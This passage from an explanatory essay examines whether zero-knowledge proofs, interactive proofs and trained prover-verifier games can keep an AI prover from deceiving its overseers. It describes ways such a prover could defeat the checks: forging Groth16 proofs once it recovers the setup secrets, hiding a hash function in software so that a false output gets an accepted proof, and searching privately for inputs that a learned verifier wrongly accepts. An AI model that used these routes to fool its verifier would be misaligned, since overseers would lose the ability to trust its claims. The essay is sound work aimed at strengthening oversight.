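
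The secrecy is also fragile. If the neutron source failed to start, the detector in the example would show 500 bubbles, and the inspectors could subtract this from 1,200 to get the secret value of 700. A slight misalignment could reveal the edges of components. Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, but a rejection reveals part of what the host put in the detectors. Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing the detectors together before anyone counts the bubbles, so that nobody can tell where in the image a discrepancy occurred. They conclude that cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs are a useful model for arms control, but that the direct analogy "breaks down quickly".

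*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that lets countries commit to records of their warheads and prove that they comply with a treaty without disclosing the sensitive details. These proofs cover only the records, so inspectors still need a measurement to find out whether the object in a container is the one in the record.

A drug company could try a similar physical approach by letting its partner watch an assay on a sealed sample and keeping the sample afterwards. The partner would see the result without getting a sample to analyse, though it would still need assurance that the vial contained the molecule on offer. This approach seems harder to apply to the medical file, because the physician has to read it to judge it.

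## Provers that may break the cryptography

An AI system that could forge a laboratory's digital signature could invent any assay result, and its zero-knowledge proof would still pass every check. The comparison with AI oversight therefore holds only if a cheating prover cannot break the assumptions behind soundness. Cryptographers have tried and failed for decades to break those assumptions. This is good evidence that provers with roughly the same mathematical knowledge cannot break them either, but an AI system may know more.

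### Why short proofs are arguments

Guan and colleagues point out that the succinct systems used in practice, notably in blockchains, are arguments, so they are sound only against computationally bounded provers. These systems rely on unproven assumptions, some standard and some bolder ones that make the systems faster.

If P and NP differ, a proof system that gives every true NP statement a valid proof of 1,600 bits, however long its witness, must also allow valid proofs of some false statements. Otherwise, one could settle any NP statement by trying all 2^1600 strings. That number is enormous, but it doesn't grow with the statement, so this would count as a polynomial-time method and P would equal NP. The verifier is therefore safe only as long as nobody can find the valid proofs of false statements.

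The claim that nobody can find false proofs that the verifier would accept usually means that the best known method needs about 2^128 steps. A "bounded" prover is therefore limited both in the methods it knows and in the size of its computer. A prover with a modest computer and a better method can prove false statements, and the verifier can't tell from the 2^128 estimate that such a method exists.

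Ideally, neither soundness nor secrecy would depend on such estimates, but this is almost certainly impossible for NP in general. Lance Fortnow showed in 1987 that if three-colouring had a protocol that achieved this, there would be a quick interactive proof that a graph has no valid colouring, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The idea is to run the simulator on a graph that has no valid colouring. It produces either conversations in which the verifier rejects or accepting ones that no real prover could have brought about, for instance because the verifier's supposedly random choices depend on what is in the boxes. Neither happens on a graph with a valid colouring, and a powerful enough prover can demonstrate the difference.

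Designers therefore have to choose whether to make soundness or secrecy unconditional. The three-colouring protocol of Goldreich and colleagues makes soundness unconditional, and versions with the opposite kind of commitment do the same for secrecy.

### How long each guarantee has to last

Soundness has to hold only while the prover is convincing the verifier. In a three-colouring argument, a cheating prover has to find a second way to open a box just after the verifier names an edge. If somebody learns to do this in 2035, statements that honest provers proved in 2026 will still be true.

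Encrypted data has to stay secret for as long as the secret matters. A 30-year-old employee, for example, may want a medical file to stay private for another 50 years. Anyone who records the encrypted boxes today can try to open them in 2035. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already storing encrypted data for this purpose.

This difference favors making secrecy unconditional and letting soundness depend on an assumption, since a cheating prover then has only one short opportunity to break the assumption. The argument is weaker when the prover is an AI system that may be better at mathematics than anyone else, because that prover is the party most likely to break it in time. An overseer who mainly fears false claims should prefer unconditional soundness and accept some risk that the secret will leak later.

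Proofs that people store and pass on create a further problem. If an assumption fails in 2030, someone can forge a proof that year and date it 2026. Readers would need evidence that the file existed before the failure, such as an entry on a public ledger. They would also need to know when the failure happened, and they may not find out. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

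### Asymptotic results and practical breaks

The first prominent AI result against a hardness assumption in 2026 was more theoretical. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true-or-false values for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no algorithm solves every case in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is any quantity whose ratio to n approaches zero as n grows. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found such an algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens (fragments of words). The algorithm also counts all the solutions. OpenAI's model had also found one independently. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates OpenAI's preprint to 17 October and lists a further refutation from November, by Mazor and Pass, described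 in its title as elementary.

These algorithms are useless in practice. According to Popular AI, the exponent in OpenAI's paper is of the order of n × log log n / √(log n). With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the omitted constant factor, the exponent for a formula with about a million variables would still be 97% of n. The actual algorithm is worse. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions on the list). The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm so that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, it counts solutions faster than older methods from about 2^420 clauses, down from 2^33858.

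The assumptions of cryptography could also hold even if the hypothesis were refuted. The general theorem on zero-knowledge proofs needs one-way functions, which could exist even if every NP problem had a subexponential algorithm. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is subexponential, but for n = 16,384 it still takes 2^128 steps. Mathematicians have known subexponential factoring algorithms for decades, and users of RSA, a cryptosystem that depends on factoring being hard, compensate with longer keys.

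The discrete logarithm problem is to work back from a public key to the private number k. Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys because nobody knew a subexponential algorithm for this problem on ordinary curves. The best general method takes about 2^128 steps for a 256-bit key. Guan and colleagues cite a preprint of 28 October in which Akshima, Kiltz and others use the new 3-SAT results to get a subexponential algorithm. A second paper, from 24 November, gives a deterministic one. It prompted 菅野 to write *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA 'has been broken'?"), about the elliptic-curve signature scheme ECDSA. An algorithm that builds on the 3-SAT results presumably inherits their astronomical thresholds, in which case it poses no danger to a 256-bit key.

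These results weaken the case for treating decades of human failure as strong evidence that a problem is hard. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had stood for about 25 years before two companies' models refuted it within days of each other.

### The December advisory

On 2 December 2026 the NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", and it called these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a significant threat. In a more reassuring statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) assessed that the advances "do not present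 an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Neither document named the affected algorithms.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The main evidence was a list of algorithms that organisations should look for in their systems. It includes elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, a signature scheme that mostly uses a 256-bit curve, and pairing-based cryptography, but not RSA. Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now accepts a combination of old and new key exchange that it had previously advised against, which suggests it is in a hurry.

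Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure what the list meant. Older NSA guidance had also called for P-384 or for RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Hurst guessed that the government expects surprises from AI and knows how slowly it replaces equipment. Hurst and Valsorda agree that organisations should adopt post-quantum algorithms as soon as they can.

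Hurst is right that the list cannot settle the matter. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and that the post-quantum standards do not share them. This makes part of Valsorda's reading more likely and points towards older public-key systems such as elliptic curves and RSA, though it does not show which are affected. The companies also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they spoke before the joint statement.

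Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passes on an unconfirmed rumour that attacking an N-bit curve now takes about 2^(N/3) steps instead of 2^(N/2). For a 256-bit key, this would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to about 2^85. Cook guesses that an attack would then cost around $100 million, within a factor of ten. Such an algorithm would still be exponential, so a theorist might find it less striking than the one in the October preprint. But it would reduce the work of attacking real keys by a factor of several trillion, whereas the October algorithm apparently doesn't reduce it at all. An overseer needs to know how much work it takes to break the keys actually in use, which can't be determined just from whether an algorithm is exponential or subexponential.

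Post-quantum algorithms also rest on unproved assumptions. Anthropic has published work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. The US agency NIST (2026) examined the results and remained confident in the standards, which it had issued.

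For some time, then, a few models and the people working with them had information about weaknesses that almost every verifier lacked. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. These precautions are sensible, but an overseer who relies on them to justify the soundness of an argument is reasoning in a circle, because the argument was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust the AI system.

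### Forging the proof of Google's circuits

Google's proof about its hidden quantum circuits shows what such a failure would look like. The final step wrapped a long proof in a short one using Groth16, an argument system Jens Groth published in 2016. A Groth16 proof is three points on elliptic curves and takes up a few hundred bytes at most.

Before anyone can use Groth16 for a given computation, someone has to pick several secret numbers at random, publish curve points calculated from them, and delete the numbers. Usually many people do this together, so that the numbers are gone if even one participant is honest. Recovering the numbers from the published points would require computing discrete logarithms.

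Groth16 also uses a pairing, an operation on two points that lets the verifier check a multiplication of the numbers behind them without learning those numbers. In simplified form, the verifier checks that

ab = αβ + s + δc,

where a, b and c are the numbers behind the three points of the proof, α, β and δ are secret numbers from the setup, and s depends on the statement. A prover with a valid witness can combine the published points into a proof that passes, even though it doesn't know α, β or δ.

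Someone who does know them can forge a proof without a witness. Suppose we calculate modulo 11, with α = 3, β = 5, δ = 4 and s = 2. The forger picks any a and b, say 6 and 9, whose product is 54, or 10 modulo 11. Since αβ + s = 17, or 6 modulo 11, 4c must equal 10 − 6 = 4, so the forger chooses c = 1. The check passes whether or not the statement is true.

Groth16 is zero-knowledge because Groth's simulator, an algorithm that knows the setup numbers, can produce perfect imitations of real proofs. Its soundness depends on nobody knowing those numbers. A party able to compute the discrete logarithms could recover the setup numbers and use the simulator to forge a proof that it had a circuit of any size. Keegan Ryan needed an error in Google's program to forge a record, but this party would not need one. The long proof inside the wrapper would offer no protection, because readers see only the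 wrapper.

The attacker would also have years to work, because the points from a Groth16 setup stay public that long. In a live protocol, the commitments can use fresh keys, which a cheating prover would have to break within seconds. Once someone has recovered the numbers from a Groth16 setup, every further forgery with that setup takes almost no work. If recovering them cost $100 million, an overseer would have to compare that with the value of all the false statements an attacker might want to prove.

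Nobody has reported such a forgery, and the rumoured figures may not apply to Groth16. Pairings map discrete logarithms from the curve into a finite field, where subexponential methods for computing them have existed for decades, so the security of these curves needs a separate estimate. But the NSA's list includes pairing-based cryptography, and Valsorda notes that most pairing-based cryptography uses curves of about 256 bits.

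Google's circuits would stay hidden even then, because Groth16's secrecy doesn't depend on the difficulty of discrete logarithms. Groth16 was a reasonable choice for researchers who wanted to keep a secret and whom most readers trusted, but it would be a poor one for checking a prover that might know more about elliptic curves than its verifier.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

Many arguments depend on a second assumption, about the verifier's questions. A published proof has no live verifier to ask them. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed computing the questions from the prover's messages with a hash function, much as Google's program generated its tests. In the three-colouring protocol, the prover locks the boxes for all the rounds, hashes them and uses the output, which any reader can recompute, to choose which edges to open.

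Choosing the edges with a hash function instead of a live verifier gives a cheating prover more attempts. For a graph with 100 edges, a cheating prover has at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 rounds, so a live verifier would almost certainly catch it the first time. With a hash function, the prover can change one of its random strings and hash again, in private, until the output selects only edges that pass. If one edge is faulty, this takes about 23,000 attempts, which is little work for a computer. Forcing the prover to make 2^128 attempts would require 8,828 rounds.

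The other difficulty is that security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir method treat the hash function as a random oracle, but it is a short public program that the prover can study. More rounds do not solve this. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai showed in 2003 that some protocols are sound with a live verifier but unsound no matter which hash function generates the challenges instead. Cryptographers were not greatly worried, because these protocols had been contrived to show this.

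Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found a more realistic example in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025). They examined a standard protocol for proving that a program produced a certain output. Versions of it were already in use. For every hash function, they could construct a program and an accepted proof of a false statement about the program's output. Roughly speaking, the program contains the hash function, so it can compute the question in advance. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it behaves exactly as before but has an accepted proof of whatever output the attacker wants.

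The attack doesn't require solving a hard problem, so limiting the prover's computing power doesn't prevent it. The prover does need some control over the program, which an AI system often has. Suppose a company asks a model to write accounting software, run it on confidential records and prove the result. The model could write software that passes every test of the software's behaviour but still allows a proof of a false result. The company might notice the unexplained hash function in a short program, but probably not in a long one.

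The company could write the program itself, or limit programs to ones too simple to compute the hash function. It could also use a live verifier, since a program can't predict coin tosses that haven't happened yet. The attack does not show that the Fiat–Shamir method is unsafe for every protocol, and people still use it widely. But the evidence for its safety in any given system comes from experience, and the results of 2026 made that evidence less reassuring.

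### Alternatives and what they cost

Hash-based systems such as Flock build their commitments from hash functions instead of elliptic curves, and cryptographers expect these systems to withstand quantum computers. Their proofs are much longer than Groth16's, typically tens or hundreds of kilobytes. Google could have published the hash-based proof from before the final step, but it would have needed another way to hide the circuits.

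Hash-based proof systems are still arguments, because they assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. They also normally use the Fiat–Shamir method, and some rely on unproved conjectures about error-correcting codes to keep the proofs short. Ordinary hash functions have less mathematical structure than elliptic curves, which gives a prover less to exploit. However, some proof systems use newer hash functions that are faster inside a proof but have more structure and a shorter record of resisting attack.

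Statistically sound protocols don't assume that the prover's computing power is limited. The original three-colouring protocol is one example, and rewindable proofs, which use no cryptography, are another. Even an AI system that can break every cipher can't make the verifier accept a false statement, except with the stated small probability. The drawbacks are that the verifier has to take part live, can't pass the proof on to anyone else and, in a rewindable proof, has to control everything the prover uses. By Fortnow's theorem, a protocol of this kind for all NP statements can keep the witness secret only from verifiers with limited computing power.

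The three-colouring protocol is also very long. For a graph with 60 vertices and 100 edges, the prescribed 10,000 rounds require 600,000 locked boxes. At 32 bytes each, that is about 19 megabytes to prove a claim that takes less than a page to write down.

Rahul Ilango proposed a different compromise in *Gödel in Cryptography* (2025). In *effectively zero-knowledge* proofs, the prover sends a single message, the parties need no setup, and no false statement has a valid proof. Ordinary zero knowledge is impossible under these conditions for any claim worth proving, so Ilango weakens the definition of secrecy. He drops the requirement that a simulator exist and requires only that a chosen logical system, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, have no short proof that none exists.

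The construction uses a formula F that has no solution, although the logical system contains no short proof of this. To prove a statement x, the prover shows that either x has a witness or F has a solution, without revealing which one it used. Since F has no solution, x must be true, however powerful the prover is. If F did have a solution, a simulator could use it in place of the witness. An attacker who exploited the lack of a simulator to win a checkable contest, such as producing the witness, would in effect provide a short proof that F has no solution, and no such proof exists in the system.

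Ilango's result needs two assumptions. The first is that there are single-message proofs that conceal which of several witnesses the prover used, which follows from standard cryptographic assumptions. The second is a 1989 conjecture by Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák, roughly that no single logical system gives the shortest possible proofs of everything. If either assumption fails, the proofs may lose their secrecy but remain sound. For example, some of the known single-message proofs use pairings, so a party that could compute the discrete logarithms might learn the witness but still couldn't prove a falsehood. This suits an overseer who fears deception more than disclosure. The drawbacks are that the proofs are not succinct and that the secrecy covers only harms expressible as a contest with a checkable winner.

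## Provers and verifiers that are trained instead of specified

All the protocols described so far need a verification predicate that somebody has written down, even if evaluating it involves consulting a lawyer or a laboratory. Many claims have no such predicate, for example the claim that a program does what a paragraph of ordinary English describes. One response is to train a neural network as the verifier. Researchers give it many claims labelled true or false, have a more capable network generate arguments for the claims, and adjust both networks according to how well they do.

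### Prover-verifier games

Cem Anil and colleagues introduced the basic game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). The prover receives a claim and sends one message to the verifier, which uses the claim and the message to estimate the probability q that the claim is true. The prover's loss is −log q, which falls as q rises, whether or not the claim is true. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the verifier gives a false claim a 90% probability of being true, the prover's loss is 0.11 and the verifier's is 2.30.

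The hope is that training brings the two networks to an equilibrium, where neither can reduce its loss by changing only its own strategy, and that this equilibrium is a proof system. Suppose the claim is that a number has a factor ending in 7. A verifier that accepts every claim will incur large losses on false ones, so it should learn to require something that a prover can supply only when the claim is true, such as the factor. The prover then does best by sending the factor whenever there is one.

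There are also useless equilibria. If the prover sends gibberish and the verifier ignores it, neither gains by changing its strategy alone. Paradise (2026), in the MIT lecture slides *Self-Proving Models*, explains that the order of play matters. If the verifier chooses its strategy first, knowing that the prover will then choose its own best response, the verifier can do better by demanding evidence. For claims in NP with single-message proofs, the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. This is not true if the prover chooses first or both choose at once.

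In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues played a similar game with language models. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its honest role and of incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. The verifier, a smaller model, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the honest prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool, although the main aim was to make solutions easier for people to read.

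*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) objects that this approach mixes up two goals, correctness and checkability. A model can be wrong about some problems and still give checkable proofs for others. The paper therefore trains a separate model to translate finished solutions into a checkable form, again with a faithful version and a sneaky one.

### Equilibria that are not proof systems

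Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria in which the verifier chooses first match valid proof systems, but they assumed that some deterministic verifier never accepts a false claim. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this assumption gives up most of the power of interactive proofs, since proofs with no soundness error cover only NP. They call a system valid if its completeness error and soundness error add up to less than 1, so the verifier is more likely to accept a true claim than a false one, and repetition can widen that gap. They argue that under this more realistic definition, being an equilibrium does not imply being a valid system, or vice versa.

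The equilibrium in their numerical counterexample appears to be miscalculated, but a simpler example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose training can produce only two verifiers, and nothing the prover sends affects their error rates:

- The first has a 10% chance of error on every claim. Its average loss is 0.105.
- The second has a 0.1% chance of error on 99% of claims. On the other 1%, which include both true and false claims, it has a 95% chance of error. Its average loss is about 0.031.

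The second verifier does better in the game because its average loss is lower, but it is not valid because its two errors add up to 1.9. The first verifier's errors add up to only 0.2. Conversely, honesty may not be an equilibrium even in a valid system, because the prover also benefits when the verifier accepts false claims. An honest prover may be able to get false claims accepted somewhat more often by changing its messages.

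To fix this, Hammond and Adam-Day let the two sides exchange many messages and score them on their worst cases. Let c be the verifier's highest probability of rejecting a true claim, and s its highest probability of accepting a false one. The verifier minimises c + s and the prover minimises c − s. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier choosing first. They call the resulting system a neural interactive proof.

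This is one case of a general game with any number of provers and verifiers, who send messages over channels that only some of them can see. The deciding verifier tries to output the correct label but cannot solve the problem alone. Any of the provers could solve it, but their interests differ from the verifier's. Hammond and Adam-Day compare the main versions by the problems they could cover:

| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Problems covered in theory |
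|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | 1 | One from the prover | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, one helpful and one misleading | One from a prover chosen at random | MA, which is NP with a verifier that can toss coins |
| Debate | 2 opponents | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2 that cannot communicate | Many | NEXP, where witnesses can be exponentially long |

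The last column describes what ideal players could achieve if the provers had unlimited computing power. Training may not find such players, because it ordinarily minimises the average loss instead of the worst-case loss and adjusts the networks together instead of letting one commit to a strategy first.

### A trained version of zero knowledge

To make the protocol zero-knowledge, Hammond and Adam-Day add two more verifiers. The original verifier still decides whether to accept. One of the new verifiers questions the prover and tries to produce conversations that nobody could have generated without the prover. The other, a simulator, receives only the claim and its correct label and tries to imitate those conversations.

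The score is the statistical distance between the real conversations and the simulated ones, for the claim where this distance is largest. If the distance is 0.2, even an observer with unlimited computing power could correctly tell a real conversation from a simulated one at most 60% of the time. The second verifier is trained to increase the distance and the simulator to reduce it. The prover's loss also includes the distance, so training pushes the prover towards answers that are easy to simulate. But convincing the original verifier has to take priority over secrecy, because otherwise the prover could achieve perfect secrecy by always sending the same word.

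Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the equilibria of this game are zero-knowledge proof systems, provided the problem has a statistically zero-knowledge proof. They list the one-prover version as covering all of PSPACE, which seems too broad. By Fortnow's theorem, even three-colouring almost certainly has no statistically zero-knowledge proof with a single prover.

The guarantee also applies only at an equilibrium. In practice, the second verifier is a network trained to extract as much information as it can. If it extracts nothing, a better one might still succeed. An employee protecting a medical file would be relying on the employer being unable to train a better verifier. In the three-colouring protocol, by contrast, the simulator works for every efficient verifier, including ones that nobody has thought of.

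### Experiments with graphs and code

The first experiment of Hammond and Adam-Day used 10,000 pairs of graphs with about ten vertices each. The verifier had to decide whether the two graphs in a pair were isomorphic. Its network had two layers for processing graphs and the prover's had five, so there were some pairs the verifier could not tell apart alone. With the neural interactive proof, the verifier learned to classify the isomorphic pairs almost perfectly. It could pick a vertex in one graph and see whether the prover found a matching vertex in the other. Performance did not improve with the original game, debate or the two-prover version. In the original game, the verifier cannot test the prover with a vertex because it cannot ask anything.

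They reported results for the zero-knowledge variant only on this task. As they gave more weight to secrecy in the prover's loss, the difference between real and simulated conversations tended to shrink, a relationship they describe as "roughly negative". This modest result shows that training can reduce leakage between small networks on a toy problem, but it doesn't measure how much an outsider could still learn.

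The second experiment was closer to real oversight. It used 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct human-written solution and one into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. The median change was seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifiers, both now old models. In the one-prover protocol, the researchers told the prover to get the program accepted whether or not it was correct. Over eight rounds, they fine-tuned each model on the conversations in which it had earned a reward.

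All the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained without a prover. The one-prover and two-prover neural interactive proofs gained the most, about 11% in accuracy. But part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone learned only from its own correct verdicts, which led it to reject most programs. When the researchers replaced some verdicts with the true labels during training, its accuracy rose considerably, while the accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little, rising slightly for some and falling slightly for others.

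The code experiment did not use the zero-knowledge variant. Neither experiment used the paper's more advanced methods for reducing worst-case errors, so the theorem about equilibria guarantees nothing about the trained models.

### Self-proving models

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. The verifier is an ordinary program that people write for one task and prove sound by hand. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to this verifier that the answer is correct.

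Their example is the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers. For 92 and 78 the answer is 2, and the proof is the pair −11 and 13. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 92 and 78, and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any common divisor of 92 and 78 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 2 and cannot be larger than 2. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so the soundness error is zero.

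The model's ability to find proofs is a separate matter, which they measure as an average. If a model convinces the verifier on a share β of inputs drawn from some distribution, and the soundness error is s, then the model's answers are correct on at least β − s of those inputs. They propose two ways to increase β:

- In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. One can collect these by running an honest prover. If that is too slow, one can sometimes work backwards, for example by choosing prime factors first and multiplying them to get the problem. But the model may then learn patterns in how people made the problems.
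- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces the ones that the verifier accepts. This needs no honest prover, but the model must already succeed sometimes.

They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
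|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not measured |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain transcript learning, the model gave the right answer without a valid proof on 38.5% of the pairs. Reinforcement learning helped, but it took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. Adding some steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the two numbers in the proof, to the training examples helped much more. The models also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than those examples showed, so they weren't simply copying the algorithm step by step.

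A computer can find greatest common divisors quickly, so nobody needs a prover for this task, but the experiment is useful because it shows what happens when learning falls short. If the model fails to produce a proof, the user loses a correct answer and can ask again. The model can never persuade the user of a wrong answer, however badly the training went and even if the model has access to the verifier's code. However, somebody has to write a sound verifier for each task, and each model so far works with only one verifier.

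Reinforcement learning from automatic checks has since become common in training large language models. Amit and colleagues cite its use in medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. But Paradise notes that the verifiers in this work "have rarely been provably sound", so the training makes models more capable without giving their users a guarantee.

### What a learned verifier loses

A trained verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of randomly chosen faulty programs gives a weaker guarantee than an interactive proof with a soundness error of 1%. In the interactive proof, the error comes from the verifier's coin tosses, so every false claim has at most a 1% chance of passing one run and at most a one in 10^20 chance of passing ten independent runs. The trained verifier's 1% may consist of particular programs that it gets wrong every time, and running it again on those programs would not catch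 the error.

The results of the code experiment were close to this. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each trained verifier ten times on every test program. On most programs, the verifier trained without a prover was right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. Verifiers that questioned a prover varied more in their verdicts, and the verifier in the two-prover protocol was always wrong on the fewest programs.

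A prover with a copy of the verifier can search for such programs in private, like the AI system that tried unsafe plans against a checklist. If the verifier accepts 1% of faulty programs, a prover that tries 459 of them at random has a 99% chance of finding one that passes. If the prover submits only programs that pass, the verifier accepts every faulty program the prover sends the overseer, even though it still rejects 99% of randomly chosen ones. Testing the verifier on more random programs would measure the 1% more precisely, but it would not show how often this prover succeeds.

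The prover doesn't need to plan this. If developers use the flawed verifier to train it, reinforcement learning rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so a false claim that passes becomes more likely next time. Paradise lists "verifier hacking" as one possible outcome of training with verifiers that are sound only on average.

Training a verifier also requires labels, whereas a fixed verifier for greatest common divisors needs none, because the definition of the problem determines which answers are right. In the code experiment, the labels came from human-written solutions and from tests that the buggy versions failed. This worked because there was already a fairly good way to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. But people may mislabel the claims for which overseers most need a learned verifier, such as that a plan is safe or that the diamond is still in the vault. A verifier trained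 on those labels will learn to accept what people find convincing.

### The case for learned verifiers

Defenders of learned verifiers can point out that the alternative is often no verifier at all. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that writing a formal specification for each programming task is impractical, and they expect proof systems to scale best to real AI systems if the verifier can learn the protocol. An imperfect verifier can also be useful when errors are accidental. If a model's mistakes resemble those in the training data, a verifier that catches 99% of them cuts the number that get through by a factor of 100.

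To address the problem of deliberate search, they propose adding an adversary to the game. It searches for the true claim and the false claim that the verifier handles worst, so that training can correct those errors. In theory, this gives the same equilibria as minimising the worst-case loss directly. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover serves a similar purpose. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) trains an image classifier against a misleading prover and lets the classifier decline to answer rather than confidently choose a wrong label.

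This kind of training should make verifiers harder to fool, but it exposes only the errors that the adversary can find, and a later, more capable prover may find others. The adversary also needs to know which of its claims are true, which brings back the problem of labels. And the method trains powerful models to mislead weaker ones, which Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge could lead to the manipulation of people as well.

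They also show that ordinary training on average cases can be enough if the problem is sufficiently regular. One condition is, roughly, that the chance of error changes only gradually between similar inputs, so that testing one claim also provides evidence about similar ones. Code does not meet this condition, because a verifier that overlooks a seven-character bug is right about the original program but wrong about a nearly identical one.

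*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies learned verifiers that check step-by-step reasoning. It gives conditions under which such a verifier will, with high probability on a new problem, reject every incorrect line of reasoning, whichever prover wrote it. The new problem must come from the same distribution as the training problems, so the guarantee does not cover a prover that can choose the problem as well as the argument. The learner also needs correct proofs from a "gold standard reasoner", and there may be nobody to supply them for claims beyond human judgment.

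The gap in ability between the two sides also matters. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questions another about its answer and then accepts or rejects it. The check is useful if accepted answers are correct more often than rejected ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the verdicts were little better than chance. The paper attributes this to the verifier knowing too little about the subjects to judge the arguments. An overseer who relies on a learned verifier therefore needs a way to tell when claims are too hard for it, and the verifier's accuracy on easier questions will not show this.

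Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that their methods are far from ready for complex real applications and lack the strength of the cryptographic results that inspired them. Zhang and colleagues observe that prover-verifier games have mainly been used to train models whose answers are easier to check. In that role, an error in the verifier makes the training less effective, and people can still test the finished model by other means. But if the learned verifier alone decides whether to act on a claim, the same error lets a false claim through.
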